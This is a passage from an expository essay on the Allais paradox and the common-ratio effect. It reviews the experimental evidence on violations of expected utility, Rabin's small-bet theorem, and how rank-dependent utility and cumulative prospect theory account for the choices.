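Subtracting 0.75u(0) from both sides and multiplying by four gives

0.80u(4,000) + 0.20u(0) > u(3,000)

This again reverses the first requirement. Any common factor cancels in the same way, not just four. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, trace the effect to an example in Allais's article with a factor of 100. The first choice is between 100 million francs for certain and a 98% chance of 500 million, and the second is between a 1% chance of 100 million and a 0.98% chance of 500 million.

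Schmidt and Seidl present the scaled-down choice with 100 numbered marbles, which work just like Savage's tickets:

| Option | 1–20 | 21–25 | 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | nothing |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $4,000 | nothing | nothing |

Numbers 26 to 100 pay nothing whichever option you take, so by the sure-thing principle you can ignore them. If the number is 25 or lower, one option pays $3,000 for certain and the other has an 80% chance (20 numbers out of 25) of paying $4,000, so you face the original choice again.

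Schmidt and Seidl divide the reasoning into three assumptions. Suppose a two-stage game has a 75% chance of ending with nothing at the first stage, and otherwise gives you either $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. The first assumption, independence, is that adding the first stage doesn't change which of the two you prefer. The second is that you care only about the overall odds, so the riskier two-stage game is as good as a lottery with a 20% chance of $4,000, a 5% chance of nothing and a separate 75% chance of nothing. The third, called coalescing, is that combining those two chances into a single 80% chance of nothing makes no difference. Someone who shows the common-ratio effect must violate at least one of these assumptions, so the effect alone does not prove that they reject independence.

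### The probability triangle

A diagram called the probability triangle shows what both versions have in common. For any three prizes, each point in the triangle represents a lottery over them. The point's horizontal position is the chance of the worst prize, and its height is the chance of the best. The remaining probability goes to the middle prize, so the bottom left corner represents getting the middle prize for certain. Better lotteries lie towards the top left.

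An indifference line joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Moving one percentage point to the right replaces a 1% chance of the middle prize with a 1% chance of the worst one. To compensate, the agent has to move upwards, which replaces some of the chance of the middle prize with a chance of the best one. For an expected-utility maximiser, the rise needed for each step to the right is

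slope = [u(middle) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(middle)]

The utilities are the same everywhere in the triangle, so the slope is too, which makes the indifference lines straight and parallel. A more risk-averse agent's lines are steeper but still parallel.

| Choice | Safer option (across, up) | Riskier option (across, up) | Slope between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | (0, 0) | (0.01, 0.10) | 10 |
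| C or D | (0.89, 0) | (0.90, 0.10) | 10 |
| $3,000 for certain or 80% chance of $4,000 | (0, 0) | (0.20, 0.80) | 4 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 or 20% chance of $4,000 | (0.75, 0) | (0.80, 0.20) | 4 |

The agent takes the safer option if the indifference lines are steeper than the slope between the two options, and the riskier option if they are flatter. Choosing A over B therefore requires a slope above 10, while choosing D over C requires a slope below 10. Parallel lines share one slope, so they can't satisfy both. In the common-ratio version, the slope would have to be both above and below 4.

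Someone who chooses A thinks that raising the chance of $5 million by ten percentage points doesn't make up for raising the risk of getting nothing by one point, but by choosing D the same person accepts that trade. Their indifference lines must therefore be steeper near the left side of the triangle than further right, which economists call fanning out. Choosing B and C would require lines that become steeper towards the right. Because the Allais choices don't determine the exact shape of the lines, many theories could accommodate them.

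### What Allais meant to prove

The dispute over the Allais paradox was about how a rational person should choose. Almost everyone at the colloquium already accepted that expected utility theory described real people badly. Samuelson called the theory "rather insignificant" for explaining behaviour, and only the economist Milton Friedman made a sustained attempt to defend it as a description. Mongin therefore argues that Allais did not intend the paradox as evidence that people fail to choose as the theory predicts, which is how textbooks usually present it.

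Mongin finds an argument in four steps in the 1953 article:

1. Real people do not maximise expected utility, as both sides agreed.
2. Listing axioms doesn't settle whether rational people do, since we can ask the same question about the axioms.
3. Rationality in the abstract requires only that people rank their options consistently, use objective probabilities when these are available, and respect dominance. These conditions do not imply expected utility.
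4. Anyone who finds that definition too weak can observe how people whom we have other grounds to call rational actually choose.

Allais held that a very prudent person who understood probability could choose A and D and stand by both choices. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), Allais objected that expected utility depends only on the average of the psychological values and not on their spread around it. He called the paradox "paradoxical in appearance only" and attributed it to a preference for security when certainty is within reach.

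This argument depends on first identifying rational people. In 1952 Allais surveyed about a hundred people who knew probability theory well, because they could be considered rational. He did not analyse their answers thoroughly until the mid-1970s. Mongin doubts that professional reputation or success in exams is a good test of rationality. Even with a better test, it would be easier to show from the survey that rational people may choose A and D than to show that they must.

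A few experimenters in the late 1960s and 1970s pursued Allais's question by giving people reasons for and against their choices and asking which reasons they accepted. Mongin dates the move away from this approach to 1979, when Kahneman and Tversky used versions of Allais's problems purely as evidence of how people choose.

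## How well does expected utility describe what people choose?

The best-known figures on the Allais pattern come from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article, which used hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds. In the common-consequence problem, 82% of 72 people preferred a certain 2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When a 66% chance of 2,400 was removed from both options, 83% preferred the resulting 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) point out in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty* that expected utility can therefore fit at most 35% of these people. In the common-ratio problem, 80% chose a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000.

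Some later experiments found a similar imbalance. In a Japanese twin study, *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, 49% of 1,199 respondents showed the Allais pattern and 6% showed the reverse. Other experiments found no imbalance, or the opposite one. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) re-analysed 8,947 pairs of choices from 29 articles on the common-consequence problem. A companion study by Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed 14,909 pairs from 39 articles on the common-ratio problem.

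| Problem | Experimental designs | Allais pattern | No systematic effect | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence | 81 | 46.9% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Common ratio | 143 | 59.4% | 30.1% | 10.5% |

These are percentages of designs, not of people. To classify a design, the researchers used a statistic that the economist John Conlisk proposed in 1989. If people maximised expected utility and just made occasional slips, the Allais pattern and its reverse should be about equally common. Let d be the share of people who show the Allais pattern minus the share who show the reverse, v the two shares added together, and n the number of people. The statistic is

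z = d√(n − 1) / √(v − d²)

In one of Conlisk's own experiments, 43.6% of 236 people showed the Allais pattern and 6.8% showed the reverse. The difference between these shares, d, is therefore 0.368, their sum, v, is 0.504, and the test statistic, z, is about 9.3. A design counts as showing the Allais pattern if z is above about 1.65, and the reverse if z is below about −1.65.

The statistic measures how unevenly violations split between the Allais pattern and its reverse, so a design can score high even when violations are rare. In a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, four of 79 students showed the Allais pattern and none showed the reverse. This counts as an Allais result, although expected utility fits the choices of 95% of the students.

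### How the design changes the result

Conlisk also presented the same hypothetical millions as a lottery with several stages. The share of people showing the Allais pattern fell from 43.6% to 10.8%, while the share showing the reverse pattern rose from 6.8% to 17.0%. The drop in the Allais pattern is typical. Across all the designs, listing the final probabilities instead of describing stages or frequencies made people about 14 percentage points more likely to show the pattern in the common-consequence problem and 21 points more likely in the common-ratio problem.

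The size of the prizes matters too. Blavatskyy and colleagues list 14 common-consequence designs that offered hypothetical top prizes of more than $1 million and simply stated the probabilities. In all 14, the Allais pattern was significantly more common than the reverse. The pattern is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top prize, as with Kahneman and Tversky's prizes of 2,400 and 2,500, because taking the risk then gains little.

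The reverse pattern appears mostly when the experimenter changes the probabilities. In Allais's first choice, the riskier option moves 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to nothing. The second choice is therefore between an 11% and a 10% chance of winning, which seem almost the same. In a 2013 experiment, Pavlo Blavatskyy instead moved 25 points to the top prize and 25 to nothing, so the second choice was between a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of the top one. Of the 70 participants, 4% showed the Allais pattern and 44% showed the reverse.

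In the common-ratio problem, the scaling factor has the largest effect. People are about 13 percentage points more likely to show the Allais pattern when the experimenter divides the chances of winning by 100, as Allais did, instead of by the more usual four. About a third of the papers in the common-ratio re-analysis copied Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities. The percentages in the table therefore depend partly on which problems economists like to use, and are weak evidence of how often people would violate the independence axiom in a random sample of everyday decisions.

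Splitting an outcome in two can remove the Allais effect. An "11% chance of $25,000" is the same as a "10% chance of $25,000 and a 1% chance of $25,000", but the second description makes it easier to see what two lotteries share. Earlier work by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum found that splitting outcomes this way reduced the effect. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* (Weber, 2007) tested whether this happened because people noticed the shared part.

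Weber gave 174 students at Rutgers University a series of hypothetical choices to find how large the top prize had to be before they found the riskier lottery as good as the safer one. An expected-utility maximiser would give the same answer whether the 89% chance shared by both lotteries paid $25,000 or nothing. Weber then split the outcomes in two ways, one that lined up the shared part and one that hid it, for example by dividing a 90% chance of nothing into two 45% chances.

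| Presentation | Average top prize needed when the shared part pays $25,000 | When it pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Not split | $49,007 | $33,275 |
| Split, shared part visible | $42,652 | $39,950 |
| Split, shared part hidden | $42,652 | $45,024 |

The difference was significant only for the lotteries that were not split. The effect disappeared whether the shared part was hidden or shown, so the students can't simply have noticed that part and ignored it. Weber suggests that they may have counted the ways to win and the ways to lose, since splitting gives the safer lottery more winning lines and the riskier one more losing lines. That would violate coalescing, the assumption that combining two chances of the same outcome makes no difference. Someone who counts this way may also violate independence. In a separate experiment, Weber replaced the prizes with losses of the same size and found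 a mirror image of the Allais pattern.

### Traders, the general public and large sums

If the Allais pattern were a beginner's mistake, people who deal with risk for a living should show it less. According to *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles*, John List and Michael Haigh gave students and traders from the Chicago Board of Trade two choices for real money. The first was between a certain $7 and a lottery with a 75% chance of $7, a 20% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of nothing. The second was between a 25% chance of $7 and a 20% chance of $10. Among 30 students, 43% showed the Allais pattern and 10% the reverse. Among 54 traders, the figures were 13% and 17%. Three in ten traders still violated expected utility, but in no consistent direction. Traders also differ from students in age, income and other respects, so the comparison doesn't show that trading experience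 caused the difference in their choices.

Students don't seem to violate expected utility more often than the general public. Huck and Müller gave Allais's choices to a representative sample of the Dutch public and to students in a laboratory. The table shows the percentage with the Allais pattern, followed by the percentage with the reverse pattern.

| Prizes | Dutch public | Students |
|---|---|---|
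| Hypothetical, up to about $5.7 million | 33.9% / 15.5% | 28.6% / 7.1% |
| Hypothetical, up to about $28 | 15.4% / 5.8% | 5.1% / 0% |
| Real, up to about $28 | 18.5% / 7.1% | 6.8% / 1.4% |

With every kind of prize, the public violated expected utility more often than the students did. Paying the small prizes for real had little effect on how often people violated it, but making the prizes enormous had a large effect. This could mean that people value certainty more when a fortune is at stake, or that they can't imagine how they would choose between millions.

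An experiment in Nairobi helps decide between these explanations. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, gave 955 students Allais's choices with his original probabilities. The middle prize was 100 Kenyan shillings (about $0.80) for some students and 10,000 shillings for others, and the top prize was five times as large. The largest prize was worth about $400, or four to five months' income for a student. Students in the real-money groups made only one choice each, so anyone who chose the sure payment was certain to receive it. The researchers compared the share who took the safer option in Allais's first choice with the share who took it in his second. Expected utility implies that the two shares should be equal.

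| Prizes | Safer option, first choice | Safer option, second choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 points |
| Large, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 points |
| Small, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 points |
| Large, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |

Raising real stakes a hundredfold more than doubled the gap, which is strong evidence against the idea that people follow the theory when enough money is involved. The comparison overstates how much preferences changed, because only 14.8% took the safer option in the first choice when prizes were small, and the gap could not have exceeded that. Even so, the 24-point gap with large prizes is a substantial failure of the theory. Hypothetical answers were a reasonable guide to real behaviour. Students who imagined large prizes chose more like those who could win them than students playing for small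 prizes did, although they underestimated how cautious they would be.

### When errors look like preferences

In the common-ratio problem, random mistakes can produce an imbalance in people's choices that looks like a violation of the independence axiom. Suppose that everyone maximises expected utility and slightly prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. With u(0) set to 0, the difference in expected utility is u(3,000) − 0.80u(4,000). The difference is only a quarter as large in the second choice, between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. If people's errors stay the same size, they will mistakenly choose the $4,000 option more often in the second choice than in the first.

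For example, suppose the errors follow a bell curve and are just large enough that 80% of people take the sure $3,000. When the difference shrinks to a quarter of its size, only 58% take the safer option. If each person's errors in the two choices are independent, 33% will show the Allais pattern and 12% the reverse, even though nobody's preferences violate the independence axiom. In any reasonably large experiment, this would count as an Allais result under Conlisk's statistic.

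Such errors can lower the chance that a person picks the option they prefer towards 50%, but not below it. The share who take the safer option in the second choice should therefore be at least half the share who take it in the first. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, it fell from 80% to 35%, slightly below the 40% minimum, but with fewer than 100 participants that could be chance.

The same errors would produce the reverse pattern if most people preferred the riskier option in the first choice. Experimenters usually set the sure prize high enough that most people take it, so Blavatskyy describes the common-ratio effect as "already pre-programmed" in such experiments.

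This argument is much weaker against the common-consequence problem, where the difference in expected utility between the two options is the same in both choices because the shared part cancels. Errors of a constant size should therefore produce the two violations equally often. Errors could still create an imbalance under the more specific assumption that people make more mistakes with Allais's option B, the only one of the four with three possible outcomes.

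*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate preferences from errors by asking people for values instead of choices. With Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, people would state what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what prize, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. An expected-utility maximiser gives the same amount both times. Errors make the answers vary, but under common assumptions they don't make one answer systematically higher than the other. An online experiment with 900 participants found no systematic common-ratio preference.

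The main objections to this conclusion concern the stakes and the method. Gneezy and colleagues note that the stakes were tiny: the largest possible payment was $54, the researchers paid one in five participants for one of 42 decisions, and the average payment was $1.51. They also argue that the usual way of eliciting values, a list of choices of which one is paid at random, removes the appeal of certainty because no payment on the list is really certain. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue that when choice is random, the method of comparing values is also biased and has little predictive power under standard expected-utility assumptions.

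The dispute is not settled. McGranaghan and colleagues show that simply counting choice patterns, as most of the common-ratio literature does, can't establish that people's preferences violate independence. Their own null result is good evidence about small, unlikely payments, but it may not hold for the sums in Allais's examples.

### Certainty, zero and the reverse certainty effect

Allais explained the pattern as a preference for security, which Kahneman and Tversky called the certainty effect. But in the standard problems, the certain option is also the only one that can't leave you with nothing, so people might be avoiding the chance of getting nothing rather than seeking certainty.

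Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues separated these explanations by varying the amount paid by the 89% chance that both options shared. Across six choices, that amount was $0, $5, $8, $10, $16 or $20. For the remaining 11%, the safer option always paid $8, while the riskier option had a 10% chance of paying $10 and a 1% chance of paying nothing.

- Someone who maximises expected utility takes the safer option every time or the riskier option every time.
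- Someone drawn only to certainty takes the safer option just once, when the shared part pays $8 and the safer option is therefore a sure $8.
- Someone who only wants to avoid zero takes the safer option in every choice except the one where the shared part pays $0, since in that choice both options can pay nothing.

Of 96 participants, 50 gave answers that fitted expected utility, 13 gave answers that fitted the aversion to zero, and none gave answers that fitted the attraction to certainty. No other set of answers occurred more than three times. When the researchers replaced a zero outcome with $1, the results suggested that people respond to zero itself and not just to any small amount. Thirteen people is a small group, and a single slip would have excluded anyone drawn to certainty, but the test for aversion to zero was equally strict.

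Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, looked for violations among a wide range of lotteries, not just those likely to produce the Allais pattern. They chose 45 lotteries over prizes of $10, $20 and $30, spread evenly across the probability triangle. Students at Ohio State University chose between $20 for certain and some of these lotteries. Other questions, mixed in at random, offered the same two options, each combined with the same chance of getting only $10.

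When students preferred the sure $20 to a lottery, they violated independence in 15% of the matching mixed questions. When they preferred the lottery, they violated it in 39%, by choosing the safer option in the mixed question, where it was no longer certain. This reverse certainty effect made up two thirds of all the violations. It remained more common than the opposite violation when Jain and Nielsen compared only questions on which the students as a group had equally strong preferences, so simple errors don't explain it. The effect also persisted in a version where the lowest prize was $0.

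This experiment undermines the common claim that most violations of independence come from a preference for certainty. A theory that fits only the Allais pattern would miss most of the violations observed here. The findings are still compatible with the results for Allais's own problems, which cover only a small part of the triangle and involve much larger sums.

### Why small bets cause trouble for utility curves

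Expected utility also has difficulty explaining why people who never violate independence are cautious about small bets. In 2000, Matthew Rabin proved that the usual explanation, diminishing marginal utility, has absurd consequences. If someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, expected utility implies that they would also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

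A simple version of the proof goes as follows.

1. Someone who turns down the small bet gets no more utility from the next $110 than from the last $100 they already have. Each of the next 110 dollars is therefore worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each of the last 100.
2. This is true at every level of wealth, so the value of a dollar falls by at least a factor of 10/11 with each further $110.
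3. Call the average value of each of the last 100 dollars one unit. The next $110 is then worth at most 100 units, the $110 after that at most 91, and so on. This series never adds up to more than 1,100 units, however large the gain.
4. In the other direction, the value of a dollar rises by at least a tenth with each $110 lost. The first $110 lost costs at least 110 units, the next $110 at least 121, and so on. Losing $1,000 costs more than 1,500 units.

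The person refuses the larger bet because the loss would lower their utility by more than any gain could raise it. A slight decline in the value of an extra dollar over each $110 compounds, so after becoming $10,000 richer, this person would value an extra dollar less than a five-thousandth as much as before.

Rabin's argument works even if we know how a person responds to a small bet only up to a certain level of wealth. If a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 they must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

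The theorem refutes the idea that caution over small sums comes from a utility function over total wealth. It is therefore also a reason not to measure someone's utility curve with small bets in a laboratory and use it to predict how they would invest their savings. It does not refute the independence axiom, which Rabin's cautious person may satisfy. Someone could also maximise expected utility over the gains and losses from each bet, and refuse the small one because losses hurt more than gains please. Economists call this reference dependence. Another possibility is narrow bracketing, which means treating each bet as if it were the only one and unrelated to the rest of one's money. Both are plausible, but they give up the usual assumption that a rational person cares about what they end up with. The theorem does not apply to someone who would take the $110 bet.

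### Which findings are firm?

People also violate axioms other than independence. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory as a whole by asking each participant to make 50 investment decisions. Each decision involved dividing a budget between three assets, each of which paid out in one of three equally likely states. The researchers then calculated a score for how much of the budget each person had in effect wasted through inconsistent choices. A score of 0.95 means that the person wasted at most 5%.

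| What the choices must be consistent with | Participants scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Some stable ranking of the options | 63.1% |
| A ranking that also respects dominance | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 16.1% |

At this threshold, 72% of participants failed the tests of the other axioms, and only 12% failed because of independence alone. Most people's choices were therefore too inconsistent to fit expected utility or the main theories that replace independence but keep the other axioms. The investments involved neither tiny probabilities nor life-changing sums, so the experiment provides little evidence about the Allais problems. It suggests that in more ordinary decisions, expected utility fails more often because people violate its other axioms than because they violate independence.

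The common-consequence effect is well established for large prizes and Allais's own probabilities. It has appeared among students and the general public, and in the Nairobi experiment, which used real money with stakes large enough to matter to the participants. The effect also depends heavily on presentation and on the exact probabilities, some of which reverse it, so no single rate describes how often people violate independence.

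The common-ratio effect is less secure. The pattern of choices is easy to reproduce, but researchers still dispute how much of it reflects preference and how much reflects error. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) maps the common-ratio and common-consequence effects across a wide range of probabilities and prizes, and finds regularities that the leading alternatives to expected utility don't fit. The popular explanation that people favour certainty is weaker still, since the experiments designed to isolate such a preference found either an aversion to winning nothing or the opposite effect. Rabin's result is a theorem, but its relevance to actual choices depends on how many people would turn down small favourable bets over a wide range of wealth.

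## Which theories explain the Allais choices?

Allais attributed the choices to a preference for security. Kahneman and Tversky, in *Prospect Theory*, tested that idea by turning gains into losses. Given a choice between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% of 95 people took the gamble, although its average loss is larger and its result less certain. People who simply valued security would have accepted the certain loss. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, to 25% and 20%, 58% preferred the smaller loss. Certainty seems to make gains more attractive and losses more unpleasant, as if the step from 80% to 100% counted for much more than the step from 20% to 25%.

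Probability weighting, the most common explanation of the Allais pattern, replaces stated probabilities with transformed weights when valuing a lottery. The obvious way of doing this has a serious flaw.

### How separate weights favour a worse option

The obvious way to weight probabilities is to transform each one separately, multiply the resulting weight by the value of the outcome and add up the products. The 1979 version of prospect theory mostly works like this. Suppose a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186 and a 20% chance gets 0.261, as Tversky and Kahneman's later estimates imply. For simplicity, suppose also that the value of a prize is its dollar amount.

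- A 20% chance of $100 is worth 0.261 × 100 = 26.1.
- A 10% chance of $100 with a separate 10% chance of $99 is worth 0.186 × 100 + 0.186 × 99 = 37.1.

The second lottery never pays more than the first and sometimes pays less, yet it gets the higher value. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, shows that the problem affects every weighting function that changes the probabilities. For any such function, there is some pair of probabilities whose sum has a different weight from the sum of their weights. The value of a lottery then jumps when two different prizes become equal, so lowering a prize can raise the lottery's value.

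Kahneman and Tversky dealt with this by assuming that people first edit their options and discard any that is plainly dominated. But this produces cyclic preferences. Someone with the weights above prefers the split lottery (37.1) to a sure $30, and the sure $30 to the 20% chance of $100 (26.1). If they notice that the 20% chance dominates the split lottery, they also prefer the 20% chance to the split lottery, which completes the cycle and exposes them to a money pump.

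### Weighting by rank

John Quiggin found a better solution while trying to repair a similar model that Handa had published in 1977. His central idea, as he recalls in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* (Quiggin, 2022), was that an outcome's weight should depend on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. Suppose your wage is equally likely to be any amount from $20,000.01 to $21,000.00, and you also have a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. Any particular wage, such as $20,439.72, also has about a 1 in 100,000 chance. It seems reasonable that you would give more attention to the million than to any one of those wages.

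Rank-dependent utility values a lottery in four steps:

1. Rank the outcomes from best to worst, x₁ to xₙ.
2. For each outcome, find the probability of getting that outcome or a better one, and apply the weighting function w to it.
3. Subtract the corresponding figure for the next better outcome. The difference is the outcome's decision weight.
4. Multiply each utility by its decision weight and add up the results.

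As a formula, with P(i) for the probability of getting xᵢ or better and P(0) = 0, this is

V = Σ [w(P(i)) − w(P(i−1))] × u(xᵢ)

The weighting function rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, so the decision weights always add up to one. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. For Allais's option B, which has a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, the same weighting function gives:

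| Prize | Chance of at least this much | After weighting | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% | 0.1863 | 0.1863 |
| $1 million | 99% | 0.9116 | 0.7253 |
| Nothing | 100% | 1 | 0.0884 |

The 1% chance of nothing counts as almost 9%, because it is the step between near certainty and certainty.

Rank-dependent utility never favours a dominated option. In the earlier example, the 10% chance of $100 still gets a weight of 0.186, but the 10% chance of $99 now gets only 0.261 − 0.186 = 0.075. The split lottery, which is dominated, is worth 26.0, slightly less than the unsplit one at 26.1.

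The theory can also produce the Allais pattern. Preferring A to B requires

[1 − w(0.99) + w(0.10)] × u(1m) > w(0.10) × u(5m)

and preferring D to C requires

w(0.10) × u(5m) > w(0.11) × u(1m)

Both can be true only if 1 − w(0.99) is larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10), which means the step from 99% to 100% must carry more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. Here it carries about ten times as much, 0.088 against 0.009. Under expected utility, the two steps carry equal weight.

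Someone who follows this theory still obeys part of the independence axiom. An outcome that two lotteries share doesn't affect the choice between them, provided changing it leaves the ranking of the outcomes the same. Allais's example doesn't meet this condition. Ticket 1 of option B is the only losing ticket when the 89 shared tickets pay $1 million, but it is one of 90 losing tickets when they pay nothing. Buchak's risk-weighted theory has the same mathematical form, though Buchak offers it as a standard of rationality.

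### Cumulative prospect theory

In 1992 the two psychologists combined ranks with the main psychological ideas of their earlier theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measure outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually what a person has now. They rank gains and losses separately, with the most extreme outcomes first. The value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

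so a loss hurts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A γ of 1 would leave probabilities unchanged, while a lower value exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. For gains, 1% gets a weight of 0.055, 50% gets 0.42 and 99% gets 0.91.

These parameters are medians from 25 graduate students. Over three one-hour sessions, the students chose between 56 two-outcome lotteries and various sure amounts. They received a flat fee, so their choices did not affect their pay. The table shows the median sure amount that they found as good as a chance of winning $100 or a chance of losing $100.

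| Probability | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning $100 | $14 | $25 | $36 | $52 | $78 |
| Chance of losing $100 | −$8 | −$23.50 | −$42 | −$63 | −$84 |

The 25 students tended to overpay for a small chance of winning and undervalue a large one. With losses, the pattern reversed, and they would pay extra to remove a small risk but gamble to avoid a likely loss. Of the 25, 22 showed all four tendencies. This pattern gives a single explanation of why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

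In the common-ratio problem, the value of $4,000 is (4/3)^0.88, or about 1.29, times the value of $3,000. If $3,000 has a value of 1, the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.607 × 1.29 = 0.78, so a person with the median parameters takes the sure $3,000. In the second choice, the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.261 × 1.29 = 0.34 and the 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 0.29, so the same person switches to the riskier option. Scaling down the probabilities brings their weights much closer together, from 1 and 0.61 to 0.29 and 0.26.

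The same method gives mixed results for the other Allais problems. In each row of the table, the smaller winning prize has a value of 1.

| Choice | Value of safer option | Value of riskier option | Choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain, or 80% chance of $4,000 | 1 | 0.78 | Safer |
| 25% chance of $3,000, or 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.29 | 0.34 | Riskier |
| 2,400 for certain, or 33% chance of 2,500 and 66% chance of 2,400 | 1 | 0.92 | Safer |
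| 34% chance of 2,400, or 33% chance of 2,500 | 0.339 | 0.346 | Riskier |
| $1 million for certain (A), or B | 1 | 1.49 | Riskier |
| 11% chance of $1 million (C), or 10% chance of $5 million (D) | 0.20 | 0.77 | Riskier |

The median parameters produce the Allais pattern in both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, but not in Allais's own. There, x^0.88 is nearly a straight line, so $5 million is worth 4.12 times as much as $1 million. Option B is then worth 0.1863 × 4.12 + 0.7253 = 1.49 times as much as the sure million. With this weighting function, the pattern appears only if the larger prize is worth between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as the smaller one, which would require a power function with an exponent between about 0.03 and 0.24.

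This is awkward because the evidence for the common-consequence effect is firmest for large prizes and Allais's own probabilities. One could reply that Tversky and Kahneman never asked about prizes in the millions, and that their value curve should flatten for very large sums. The bounded function used earlier for Allais's prizes, x/(x + 100,000), would bring the ratio inside the range. Applying their weighting function here is also an extrapolation, since they found it a good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the problem depends on a 1% chance.

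Later measurements don't remove the difficulty. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average exponent of 0.67 for gains. With that exponent, $5 million is still worth almost three times as much as $1 million. *A Further Examination of Cumulative Prospect Theory Parameterizations* (Neilson and Stowe, 2002) found that none of the estimates it examined could explain both gambling on unlikely gains and the Allais choices.

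### An infinite price for the St. Petersburg game

*Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* (Blavatskyy, 2005) showed that overweighting small chances also brings back the older paradox. The player wins at least $2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, and more than that with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the decision weight of the $2ⁿ prize is w(1/2ⁿ⁻¹) − w(1/2ⁿ). For very small p, the weighting function w(p) is close to p^0.61, so this weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 2^(−0.61n), while the value of the prize grows as 2^(0.88n). Each further toss therefore adds about 2^0.27, or 1.21, times as much as the one before, and the total is infinite.

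Without weighting, the probabilities would shrink as 2^(−n), fast enough to keep the total finite. The same value curve would then make the game worth about $16.

The theory still predicts too high a value for the game when the bank's funds are limited. If the bank can pay at most about $1 million, the game's expected value is $21, but its predicted value under the theory's median parameters is about $330, far more than people typically bid.

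If the utility curve never gets steeper, a lottery with a finite expected value cannot have infinite expected utility. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, proved that such a lottery can have infinite value under cumulative prospect theory. Suppose the prize starts at $1.80 and grows by 80% with each toss instead of doubling. The expected value is $9, but the lottery has infinite value under the theory's median parameters.

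There are several possible repairs, each with a cost:

- Require the exponent of the value function to be lower than γ. This makes the St. Petersburg game finite, but only two of the eight studies that Blavatskyy tabulated meet the condition. The averages in Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis are almost on the boundary, at 0.67 and 0.68, although the second figure combines different kinds of weighting function.
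- Apply the theory only to lotteries whose prizes have a limit, or whose extreme prizes are rare enough. Rieger and Wang point out that this is unsatisfactory when an analyst uses the theory to search for the best possible investment, because the search may end at an option with infinite value.
- Put a ceiling on the value function. This works for every lottery, and could also help with Allais's millions, but has the drawbacks of any bounded utility function.
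- Change the weighting function so that it isn't infinitely steep at zero.

Rieger and Wang propose a function of the last kind:

w(p) = (4 − 4b)p³ − (6 − 6b)p² + (3 − 2b)p

where b is between 0 and 1, and a smaller b means more distortion. It never multiplies a small probability by more than three, so every lottery with a finite expected value gets a finite value. However, it also removes much of the reason to buy lottery tickets. With the 0.88 exponent, a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million would be worth at most 53 cents, about half its expected value. Tversky and Kahneman's function has the opposite problem and makes the same ticket worth about $69.

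Another popular weighting function, exp(−(−ln p)^γ) from Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function*, doesn't help either. When γ is below 1, its weights shrink so slowly as probabilities approach zero that the St. Petersburg game has infinite value for any positive exponent of the value function. All these infinities depend on weights for probabilities far smaller than anyone has measured, so they are evidence against the formulas more than against the idea that people overweight small probabilities.

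### Fanning out

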